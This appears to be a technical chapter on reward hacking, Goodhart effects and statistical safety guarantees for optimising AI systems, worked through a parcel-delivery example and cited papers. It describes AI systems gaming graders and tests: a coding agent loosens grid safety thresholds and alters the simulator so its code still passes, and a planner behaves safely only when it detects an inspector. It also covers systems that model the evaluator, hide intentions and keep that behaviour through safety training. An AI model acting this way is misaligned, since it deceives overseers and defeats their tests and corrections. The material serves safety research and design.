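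This is a worst case, and many reward models will do better. But it means a low average error alone does not guarantee a good result. The designer also needs to know, or limit, how far the new behaviour will move.

### What a penalty on changed behaviour can guarantee

Limiting the movement is called *regularisation*. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows as the new policy departs from a trusted one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to show how large the penalty should be. Suppose the measured reward and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ under the trusted policy. If $\tilde\Delta$ and $\Delta$ are the changes in measured and true reward, each in standard deviations, then

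$$\Delta\;\geq\;\frac1r\left(\tilde\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.9 and a divergence of 99, the measured reward has to rise by more than 4.3 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any real improvement. With the same correlation and a divergence of 1, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations is enough.

RLHF normally penalises the *KL divergence* rather than the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared divergence is based on the average of the ratio $q/p$ under the new policy, while the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm. A policy that always picks a plan with an old probability of 1% therefore has a chi-squared divergence of 99 but a KL divergence of only 4.6. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not rare enough, some policies can achieve an arbitrarily high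 score with almost no gain in true value, even with a KL penalty. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, optimising with the penalty increases true value. A harm estimate between 0 and 1 can't have enormous errors, but a cost model's raw score might.

The penalty in RLHF compares the probabilities of individual actions, but small changes to each action can gradually lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could stay close to the trusted one at every step, giving slightly less insulin, and still leave patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They proved that no penalty on action probabilities alone, however the designer scales it, can guarantee against a loss of true reward. Their formula instead uses the divergence between the two policies in the situations they encounter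 and the actions they take there.

They compared the two approaches in simulations with deliberately flawed rewards. The traffic reward was average speed, which the system raised by blocking motorway on-ramps. The pandemic reward left out the political damage caused by restrictions, and the glucose reward put too much weight on saving money on insulin. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

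| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the disaster, but only the second clearly improved on the trusted policy in all three simulations. These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which a designer would have to find without seeing the true reward. The two ways of comparing policies are the same for a chatbot that answers a single question, but they differ for an agent that takes many steps.

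### Wrong predictions and wrong judgements

Many systems judge a plan by using a *world model* to predict its outcomes and then applying the concept model to those predictions. Either step can go wrong. For example, the company's planner may predict a 10% chance of rain when the real chance is 15%, and its classifier may underestimate the damage that rain does to a parcel.

Let $P$ be the real distribution of outcomes and $\hat P$ the predicted one. Adding and subtracting the true harm of the predicted outcomes gives

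$$\mathbb E_P[c]-\mathbb E_{\hat P}[\hat c]=\big(\mathbb E_P[c]-\mathbb E_{\hat P}[c]\big)+\mathbb E_{\hat P}[c-\hat c].$$

If harm always lies between 0 and 1, the first part, the prediction error, is at most the *total-variation distance* between $P$ and $\hat P$. This is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, and it is 0.05 in the rain example. If the second part, the concept model's error, is at most 0.02, the true harm exceeds the estimate by at most 0.07. To keep true harm within 0.10, the company must reject every plan with an estimated harm above 0.03.

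This margin causes more false rejections, since many plans with an estimate of 0.06 are acceptable. If the two errors added up to more than 0.10, no plan could pass. The concept error also has to be small on the outcomes that the world model predicts, some of which never happen, so a test on photographs of real doorsteps may not be enough.

Separating the errors helps the company decide what data to buy. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) derives the best way to divide a budget between observations of what happens and labels for how good it is. As labels become cheaper relative to observations, the best plan includes a larger share of labels. The paper also shows that random noise in the labels doesn't bias training and matters less as the number of simulated runs grows, whereas adding runs doesn't remove a systematic bias. Staff who consistently overlook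 theft are therefore a bigger problem for the company than staff who occasionally mislabel a porch.

### A thousand steps

Suppose each step of a long task has a 0.1% chance of a harmful false acceptance, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

To keep this below 5%, the chance per step has to be about one in 20,000. Real errors are often correlated. If the classifier misjudges one porch on a daily round, it will probably misjudge it every day, while other rounds have no trouble. For the same average error rate, correlation makes harmful runs less likely but more damaging.

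Prediction errors can grow faster than this, because each wrong prediction becomes the starting point for the next. The classic result is the *simulation lemma*, which *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) states as

$$\text{error in total reward}\;\leq\;\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in judging one step, and $\epsilon_T$ is the largest total error in the predicted probabilities of what comes next. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later steps, so about $1/(1-\gamma)$ of them matter. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the total is at most 100. A judging error of 0.001 then adds at most 0.1 to the error in the total, while a prediction error of 0.001 can add almost 5. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that some researchers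 therefore limit their systems to predicting fewer than ten steps ahead.

Imitating trusted behaviour has the same difficulty. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) selects recordings of safe behaviour and trains a policy to copy them. If the copy has an average total-variation error of $\epsilon$ per step over $T$ steps, and the cost of each step is at most $c_{\max}$, its total cost exceeds that of the original by at most $2T^2c_{\max}\epsilon$. With 1,000 steps and an error of 0.1%, this bound is $2{,}000\,c_{\max}$, twice the highest possible total cost. The paper concludes that the bound is far too loose to certify anything in practice.

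Other bounds are often loose too. Timor and colleagues tested a version of the simulation lemma on 525 simulated problems with known errors. The bound held every time, and at the median it was about 65 times the real gap. But in the closest cases the gap came within 0.1% of the bound, so a designer can't estimate the gap by dividing the bound by 65. It seems more sensible to use such formulas to see which errors matter, and to measure the finished system directly.

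### Selecting a candidate and then testing it

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* builds this kind of measurement into language model training. The method first splits the available requests into two sets and keeps one for a final test.

1. **Selection.** They train a candidate for reward on the first set, under a limit on estimated harm that is stricter than the real one. The average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the threshold.
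2. **Test.** They run the candidate on the held-out set and calculate an upper confidence limit for its average cost. If the limit is above the threshold, they discard the candidate and report that they found no solution.

The stricter limit is needed because training checks so many versions against the same data that one of them can look safe by luck. It makes the candidate more likely to pass, but the guarantee comes entirely from the second stage. With $m$ held-out answers, an average cost of $\bar c$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the upper limit is

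$$\bar c+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. Suppose 4,000 answers have a standard deviation of 3 and the threshold is zero. The margin is then 0.06, so a candidate with an average cost of −0.10 passes and one with −0.05 fails.

The researchers allowed a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model. In 30 repetitions with a small language model, every candidate passed its test and none proved unsafe on a large separate set. In another experiment they tried five thresholds, from 0 down to −12, once each. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They also trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with each method and had an OpenAI model compare the two versions' answers to 100 new requests. It rated the new method's answers less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with the rest tied. It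 rated the new method's answers more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30.

This is better than training to a limit and hoping the result meets it. However, the guarantee, like Safe RLHF's limit, covers only the average cost, and it doesn't establish that the cost model's score measures harm. The researchers trained that model on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that set the score's zero point in Safe RLHF.

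Even with those labels, the zero may be unreliable. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* points out that five answers to a request produce ten comparisons but only five labels, and gives an example in which the comparisons push an answer labelled safe into the unsafe range. A designer who wants a guarantee about harm should either have people label a sample of the held-out answers or add the concept model's own error to the limit.

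### How many clean trials are enough?

If people can check each trial for real harm, the calculation is simpler. Suppose the company watches 3,000 independent deliveries and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing none would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, $n$ trials without a violation give a 95% upper bound of roughly $3/n$ on the rate. If one violation occurs, the company needs about 4,700 trials to make the same claim.

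High-confidence RLHF ran 30 times without a failure, which puts its failure rate below 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. However, the runs were not fully independent, because they resampled their training data from the same pool.

A rate of 0.1% per step still allows a 63% chance of harm over 1,000 steps. To show that the chance is below 5%, the company would need to observe about 60,000 steps without harm. It could instead observe 59 complete harm-free runs of 1,000 steps each, which takes about the same effort but doesn't assume that the steps within a run are independent.

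Repeated trials of the same case are worth less than trials of different cases. Tang and colleagues show that extra answers to the same requests can't make up for having too few requests. Under their bound, one answer per request is best if every answer takes the same resources. If reading a new request takes eight times the resources of generating an answer, four answers per request is best.

The company must also not keep testing models until one passes. If it tests twenty unsafe models and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A designer who plans to choose among several candidates can widen the margin in advance. Tang and colleagues' formula gives a margin for sampling error about 54% wider for choosing the best of 1,000 versions at 95% confidence than for testing a single version.

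### When the figure lapses

The 3,000 trials apply only to the policy that the company tested. If further training changes the planner, the new version may choose plans that the old one almost never tried, and an optimiser may favour the plans that the concept model gets wrong. The trials still provide some evidence about the new version if the change is limited. If the new policy is never more than $\beta$ times as likely as the old one to take any action in any situation, its violation rate for a single decision is at most $\beta$ times the old rate, given the same mix of situations. With $\beta=10$, an upper limit of 0.1% on the violation rate becomes 1%. Over several steps, the ratios multiply. If each action can become twice as likely, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 1,024 times as likely.

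In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a procedure for deciding how far a new policy may move from a safe one. They start with records of the safe policy's actions and violations. For each possible cap on the ratio, they estimate the new policy's risk by giving more weight to the recorded actions that it would take more often. They then choose the highest cap for which the estimated risk, plus a safety margin, is acceptable at that cap and at every lower one. Checking each cap on its own and choosing the highest that looks safe would favour policies whose risk the data happen to understate.

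The system then draws actions from the new policy and randomly rejects some, so that its behaviour stays within the cap. The user chooses the acceptable risk and doesn't have to guess a penalty weight. In an experiment on designing biological molecules, moderate limits improved the results because the system wasted fewer attempts on designs that couldn't work. The guarantee accounts for the change in policy, but it assumes that the surroundings stay the same and that the records show violations correctly.

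Reweighting the trials does not help if the system can tell tests from ordinary use. A planner might leave parcels only on sheltered porches when an inspector's account is logged in, and in recycling bins the rest of the time. Its 3,000 clean trials would then measure only its behaviour under inspection, and its violation rate the rest of the time could be anything. The company could check a random sample of ordinary deliveries afterwards, with nothing to identify them beforehand, but any harm would already have happened.

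## Recognising when the optimiser exploits the model

Trials of one version of the planner don't cover the next, so the parcel company also has to watch for exploitation of the concept model while the planner is changing. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the planner picks the plans with the highest scores, and a plan can score highly either because it is good or because the concept model overrates it. A wider search finds more of both. On average, the winning plan is worse than its score suggests, which decision theorists call the *optimiser's curse*.

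The harm from exploiting a model's errors depends on where those errors are. Suppose a plan's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scored of 4 plans then scores about 1.5 above average, and the best-scored of 100 about 3.5. Half of each figure is error, but the real gain still grows from 0.7 to 1.8. A company that searched more plans would therefore choose a better one, even though it would fall further short of its score. The company would end up worse off only if the highest scores belonged mostly to bad plans.

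### Three answers to one request

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A language model has three possible answers to a request. Each answer's score gives 60% of its weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature that people's comparisons happened to reward, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Score |
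|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On the model's ordinary answers, the score is a good guide. Its correlation with true quality is 0.88, and the answer that it badly overrates turns up only one time in fifty. Now suppose the system draws $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. It returns the third answer whenever the sample contains it, and otherwise the first answer if it has that. The expected true quality is

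$$0.4\,(1-0.98^n)+0.9\,(0.98^n-0.49^n)+0.6\,(0.49^n).$$

| Answers drawn | Chance of returning the third | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Four draws give the best result. Up to that point, the search mostly replaces the second answer with the first. With four draws, the system returns the second answer only 6% of the time, so replacing it further gains little, and more draws mainly raise the chance of finding the third. From 19 draws onwards, the system does worse than if it had returned a single answer at random. The score rises throughout, so anyone who watched only the score would keep adding draws. Gans's own version trains the model with a KL penalty instead of drawing repeatedly, and true quality in that version falls towards 0.4 as the penalty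 weakens.

Answers like the third are hard to avoid. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the way a reward model compresses everything people care about into one number. Very different behaviours can then get the same score, as when a valid proof and a fabricated one both end in the right answer. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce. Strong optimisation also pushes a system towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features.

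### How much search the data will support

The standard measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used one reward model, the gold model, in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its preferences. When they optimised against one of these imperfect copies, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and then fell. They also varied the number of comparisons used to train the copies, but found no simple rule for its effect.

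Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for that rule in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies that copy it have between 0.6 and 4 billion. A small language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 requests, and the gold model judged them in 300 pairs per request. For each proxy size, the team compared ten versions trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these judgements. Each version then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests. The team repeated this with many different numbers of answers and recorded each version's highest average gold score.

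This peak rose with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between versions, against 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. $\log M$ explained nearly as much (99.0%), and it did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the team added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. With the two larger proxies and clean labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns, so that finding is more certain than the exact formula.

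Aouad and his co-authors also derived the formula from a simple model. Suppose the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one request. Whatever method a system uses to learn from $M$ comparisons, its average gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

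where $K$ is the KL divergence from a policy that knows nothing about quality. There are two limits here:

- **Movement.** The uninformed policy gains nothing on average, and a policy within $K$ nats of it can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.
- **Data.** The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the request. The best of that many normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above average.

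If 1% of answers are relevant, 3,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.9 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow 4.2. Doubling the gain from 2.9 to 5.8 would take about 690 million comparisons. The formula also suggests optimising until the two limits meet, which happens at a divergence of 4.1 nats with 3,000 comparisons and 8.7 nats with 300,000. Optimising less than this wastes some of the data, and optimising further can only exploit the proxy.

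Aouad and colleagues keep the square-root law of 2022 and add the missing variable. Their formula describes the peak of each curve but doesn't cover how fast quality falls afterwards. They also used their proxies to choose among answers from an unchanged language model, and used a model in place of human judges, which is convenient but imperfect. The gold scores they examined were somewhat skewed, not normally distributed as in the theory, but the formula still fitted.

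### When competence is the danger

A fall from 0.84 to 0.47 is disappointing but not catastrophic. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when the same mechanism would cause a catastrophe. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. A less capable agent could hardly get any change accepted.

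In this model, designers fix a proxy reward in advance. The agent then learns how the world works and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. The result counts as catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold between two baselines. The upper baseline is the best an agent could do without knowing anything about the world or what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and stays there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the true value of pursuing an arbitrary objective with great skill.

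To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

$$\frac{1}{p_{\max}}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(u)\big).$$

Here $v$ is the threshold and $u$ is the lower baseline plus half the standard deviation of the outcomes there. $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$. The term $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over the worlds it might be in.

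A simplified case shows the reason for dividing by $p_{\max}$. Suppose outcomes fall into a million groups and the agent will be able to reach only one of them. The designers don't know which, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in most of the groups. The designers therefore need about a million times as much information as they would for one group.

The size of the bound depends on $v$, $u$ and $p_{\max}$. If $v$ is 0.5, $u$ is 0.001 and $p_{\max}$ is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. Marklund and his co-authors expect the proxy to need far more information. They suggest that describing one acceptable future for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designers would need millions or billions of such descriptions.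 The argument depends mostly on these estimates, and nobody has measured the actual quantities.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so if you learn that one outcome is bad, you learn nothing about any other. Concept models are useful only because this assumption is false. An extended version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within known groups of similar outcomes and none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that such generalisation would help little, since similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. Their argument is less convincing for a concept such as "poisonous", where one lesson applies to many cases that otherwise have little in common. The theorem's other assumptions are that the proxy never changes and that what people want is independent of what the agent can achieve.

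They also prove a converse, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers can supply, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure beat the upper baseline, provided that some of the best uninformed policies really are better than others. Gans's three answers show why this is plausible. Score and quality are positively correlated at the start, so a little pressure helps, even though a lot does harm. But the law only establishes that a suitable proxy and level exist. A particular poor proxy may not help, and the law provides no way to find the right level of pressure for it.

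### Does the model have to withstand an attack?

Researchers disagree about whether a safe design should need a concept model that can withstand an optimiser's deliberate search for its errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the research nonprofit FAR AI, notes that most alignment schemes use a helper model to train or check the main system. It rates how likely the main system is to exploit the helper in five kinds of scheme.

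| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems helping people to supervise | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation extended by letting copies consult each other | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

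The ratings are subjective. All five schemes carry some risk, but only the two in which the helper supplies the signal that training maximises are rated high-risk. An auditing tool is safer because it normally supplies no such signal. But if training rewards a system for satisfying a monitor, the system may learn to do that without behaving any better.

FAR AI doubts that greater capability will remove the problem. KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but FAR AI's researchers trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of their games, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. FAR AI estimates a 20% chance that the general problem is solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it is solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it is never solved. It therefore favours alignment methods that would still work if the helper system is vulnerable.

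Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks that a design which needs an unbreakable evaluator has already gone wrong. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about plans that she would judge to be hard work. At first, he behaves well in either case. But suppose she has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, rates plans that involve the teacher more highly. The boy who cares about her judgement starts spending his time near the gym. As he becomes cleverer, he discovers arguments and tricks that would make her give absurdly high marks to almost anything. The boy who cares about working hard can be wrong about what counts as hard work, but he has no reason to look for such tricks.

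Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that is secure against a system as intelligent as the one it evaluates. He wants designers to stop building agents that aim for a high rating, and to stop treating a search over every possible plan as the ideal form of reasoning. He doesn't object to using an evaluator to give rewards during training, since a system shaped by rewards doesn't necessarily want them. He expects much less trouble when an agent has only a few simple actions.

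One critic asked how anyone would produce the first boy. Training might instead produce a boy who loves a challenge and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades collapse. Slightly wrong values can fail in much the same way as a slightly wrong evaluator, so a fair comparison has to consider both. Another reply was that many agents already contain the adversary. In a common design, one network predicts the consequences of actions, a second proposes actions and a third estimates how good the results are. The planner searches for whatever the third network rates most highly. In unfamiliar surroundings, that network will have errors that training never exposed, and the planner may find them.

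Turner's defenders answered that an agent with a mostly correct idea of a diamond has learned from experience to think about things like geology. It has never had a reason to look for flaws in its idea of a diamond, and doing so wouldn't help it make diamonds.

They may well be right about what such an agent would look for, but a search can select for errors without anyone looking for them. No part of the system in Gans's example is trying to get a high score, yet it still returns the third answer. Similarly, a parcel planner that optimises only for speed still picks the plan involving the recycling bins. A limit or a veto therefore has to withstand whatever the search for reward turns up, though considering fewer plans reduces the danger.

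Turner's exception for training depends on what systems learn from being graded. Wang and colleagues cite recent evidence that a system trained on seemingly harmless shortcuts can learn a more general strategy of modelling the evaluator as separate from the task. They add that this strategy can lead the system to hide its intentions, and that such behaviour can survive later safety training.

More varied training might strengthen this tendency, although that is only a conjecture. A habit such as always going right helps only in certain games, whereas working out what the grader rewards could help in any task. If so, designers who add variety to prevent narrow habits may encourage this broader one.

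### Signs that the gains have stopped being real

Wang and his co-authors sort exploitation into four kinds by what the system exploits, which helps a designer decide where to look. The parcel company could encounter all four.

| Weak point | In language models | In parcel delivery | A check that might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface features | Longer or more flattering answers | Photographs framed to look like a typical porch | Compare cases that differ only in that feature |
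| Shortcuts | A right answer with invented reasoning | Judging safety by postcode and ignoring the doorstep | Inspect the steps as well as the result |
| The evaluator | Wording that sways an AI judge | Delivery notes written to persuade the classifier | Use a second evaluator of a different kind |
| The surroundings | Rewriting the tests | Switching off the complaints log | Keep records that the system can't change |

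The clearest sign that the optimiser is exploiting the model is a score that keeps rising while human judgements of the output do not. The designers have to keep these judgements out of training, or the system will optimise against them too. They also need enough judgements to detect a fall in quality. Suppose true quality in Gans's example is the chance that a careful person approves of the answer. Between 4 and 20 draws, approval falls from 84% to 73%, while the average score rises by 0.013. People would have to judge about 210 answers at each setting to give an ordinary significance test an 80% chance of detecting this fall. The method fails if the judges can't see the harm, so the parcel company should check whether parcels arrived and not just ask people to rate photographs.

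A second sign is that the outputs become less varied, but this is harder to interpret because successful optimisation also narrows them. Two separate runs return the same answer 48% of the time with one draw, 76% with four draws, when quality is at its best, and 77% with a hundred, when quality is very poor.

Checking which outputs are becoming more common is more informative. With four draws, the first answer is 1.8 times as frequent as originally and the third is 3.9 times as frequent. Average quality is still at its peak, but anyone who read the fastest-growing answer would already have found the problem. Real outputs rarely repeat word for word, so designers would first have to group similar ones, and a poor grouping could hide bad outputs among good ones.

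The third sign is disagreement within an *ensemble*, a set of models trained separately to judge the same thing. Suppose a second scorer, trained on different people's comparisons, scores the three answers 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Its scores differ from the first scorer's by 0.02 on each of the first two answers and by 0.24 on the third. The system could send answers with large disagreements, like the third, to a person before anyone knows what is wrong with them.

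### Trusting the least favourable model, and stopping early

An ensemble can also change what the optimiser pursues. A *worst-member* rule gives each output its lowest score from any model in the ensemble. With the two scorers above, the answers get 0.60, 0.48 and 0.40, so the first answer now ranks highest. Drawing 100 answers then gives an average true quality of almost exactly 0.9, compared with 0.47 under the first scorer alone.

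Like the intersection of several classifiers, the rule fails when all the members make the same mistake. If the second scorer had learned from the same people as the first, it might have given 0.61, 0.47 and 0.66. The lowest scores would then be 0.61, 0.47 and 0.64. The search would choose the third answer as before, and the scorers would hardly disagree about it.

In experiments with language models, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles of reward models help against over-optimisation, while Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) concluded that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Models that share an error will not reveal it by disagreeing, so a designer should spend money on making the members different, with separate labellers and perhaps different kinds of model, before paying for more of them. If one model's low score is enough to mark down an output,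 the ensemble will also penalise some good but unusual outputs.

*Early stopping* limits the search without changing the score. In Gans's example, quality is highest when the search stops at four draws, and stopping anywhere from three to seven comes within 0.012 of that. Stopping at two draws loses 0.04 in quality, while continuing to a hundred loses 0.38, so a designer who is unsure should stop sooner.

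The peak is hard to locate. Aouad and colleagues could find it because they had the gold model's scores for every answer. Their formula roughly indicates how the stopping point should move as the data grow, but it depends on the fraction of relevant answers, which nobody knows for a real task. In practice, the designer has to estimate the peak from held-out human judgements, collected often enough to notice a decline before the system has gone far past the peak.

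Stopping where average quality peaks can also make a bad answer more likely. In the example, average quality is highest with four draws, but they return the third answer 7.8% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. If the third answer were dangerous instead of merely poor, the company should have stopped at one draw.

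## Limiting an AI to what a trusted person would do

A single draw was safest in that example because it left the language model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. Staying close to ordinary behaviour can serve as a constraint if that behaviour is that of somebody the designers trust. The designers train a *reference policy*, a concept model of "what a careful person would do", to predict the trusted person's actions. They then let the AI look for reward without departing far from those predictions.

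### A price on unusual plans

In the most common version, the AI maximises its reward minus a charge for its KL divergence from the reference:

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p).$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI's policy, $p$ is the reference, and the *temperature* $T$ is the price of each nat of divergence. The best policy multiplies each plan's reference probability by an exponential function of its reward:

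$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/T}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which rewrites the objective as

$$T\log Z-T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs that starts from the reference and uses reward as evidence.

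The odds between two plans depend only on their reference odds and the difference in their rewards, as *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, points out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)}=\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{T}\right).$$

The parcel company's careful drivers take everything back to the depot (plan A) 5,000 times as often as they throw parcels over hedges (plan E), but E earns 30 more. At a temperature of 5, the exponential factor favours E by about 400 to 1, so A is still 12 times as likely. At a temperature of 2, the factor is over 3 million, and E becomes about 650 times as likely.

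The table shows the results for all five plans under this formula and under a second method, which the next part explains. Plan B is to hand parcels to people who answer the door. Plan C also uses sheltered porches, and plan D uses recycling bins on collection day.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | E | Average reward | Average true harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful drivers | 50% | 40% | 9.9% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 2.8 | 0.02 |
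| KL penalty, $T=5$ | 23% | 50% | 23% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 5.3 | 0.07 |
| KL penalty, $T=2$ | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 5.5% | 91% | 28.7 | 0.92 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.5$ | 0 | 80% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 5.6 | 0.04 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.1$ | 0 | 0 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 8.1 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.001$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 21.0 | 0.91 |

The KL policy changes quickly between the two temperatures. At 3, it already throws parcels over hedges 32% of the time.

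A high temperature can also prevent useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter language model on programming problems with a grader that it could exploit. Without regularisation, the model exploited the grader in 49.8% of cases under one of the prompts. A heavier KL penalty suppressed this, but mostly by preventing useful learning as well, and the model's accuracy stayed within three points of where it had started.

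Better labels can also protect against rare bad plans, if people label the right cases. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which an automated judge overrates some bad outputs and each label corrects the score of one output. Suppose there are 1,000 of these bad outputs, and together they make up 0.1% of what the original model produces. By the paper's formulas, even 1.8 million labels on the model's ordinary outputs would almost certainly leave some bad ones for a strong optimiser to find. About 20,000 labels would probably be enough if people labelled outputs that an optimised model might favour. This method also reduced exploitation in experiments on clinical notes and flattery. It assumes that the judge's scores are never too far from the truth, which designers usually can't check.

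### Drawing from the best tenth

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises a different limit, which Jessica Taylor called *quantilization*. A quantilizer ranks the reference's plans by reward, keeps the highest-ranked plans that together make up a fraction $q$ of the reference's probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its reference probability. In the van example, plans C, D and E together make up exactly the top tenth, so with $q=0.1$ the planner picks among these three and chooses C 99% of the time.

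No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the reference. If $c(x)$ is a cost that the reward leaves out, and it is never negative, then

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_q}[c(x)]\;\leq\;\frac1q\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p}[c(x)].$$

The careful drivers' average harm is 0.019, so a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ can cause an average harm of at most 0.19, and it actually causes 0.11. With a KL penalty at a temperature of 5, E is 186 times as likely as it is for the drivers. A quantilizer with $q=0.5$ earns slightly more than the KL-penalised policy and causes about half the harm.

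Taylor also proved that this is the best possible guarantee of its kind. If a policy makes some plan $t$ times as likely as the reference does, that plan might account for all the hidden cost, and the expected cost would then be $t$ times as high. A designer who knows only the reference's average cost must therefore cap this ratio, and a quantilizer gets the most reward under any given cap. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy, which ordinary RLHF also uses.

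A quantilizer's guarantee depends on hidden costs never being negative. Suppose careful drivers occasionally lose a parcel but also do customers unrecorded favours that make up for it. Their average hidden cost is zero, but a quantilizer might drop the favours and keep the losses. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If hidden losses can't exceed a known limit but hidden benefits can be any size, either exact imitation or pure optimisation has the best guarantee.

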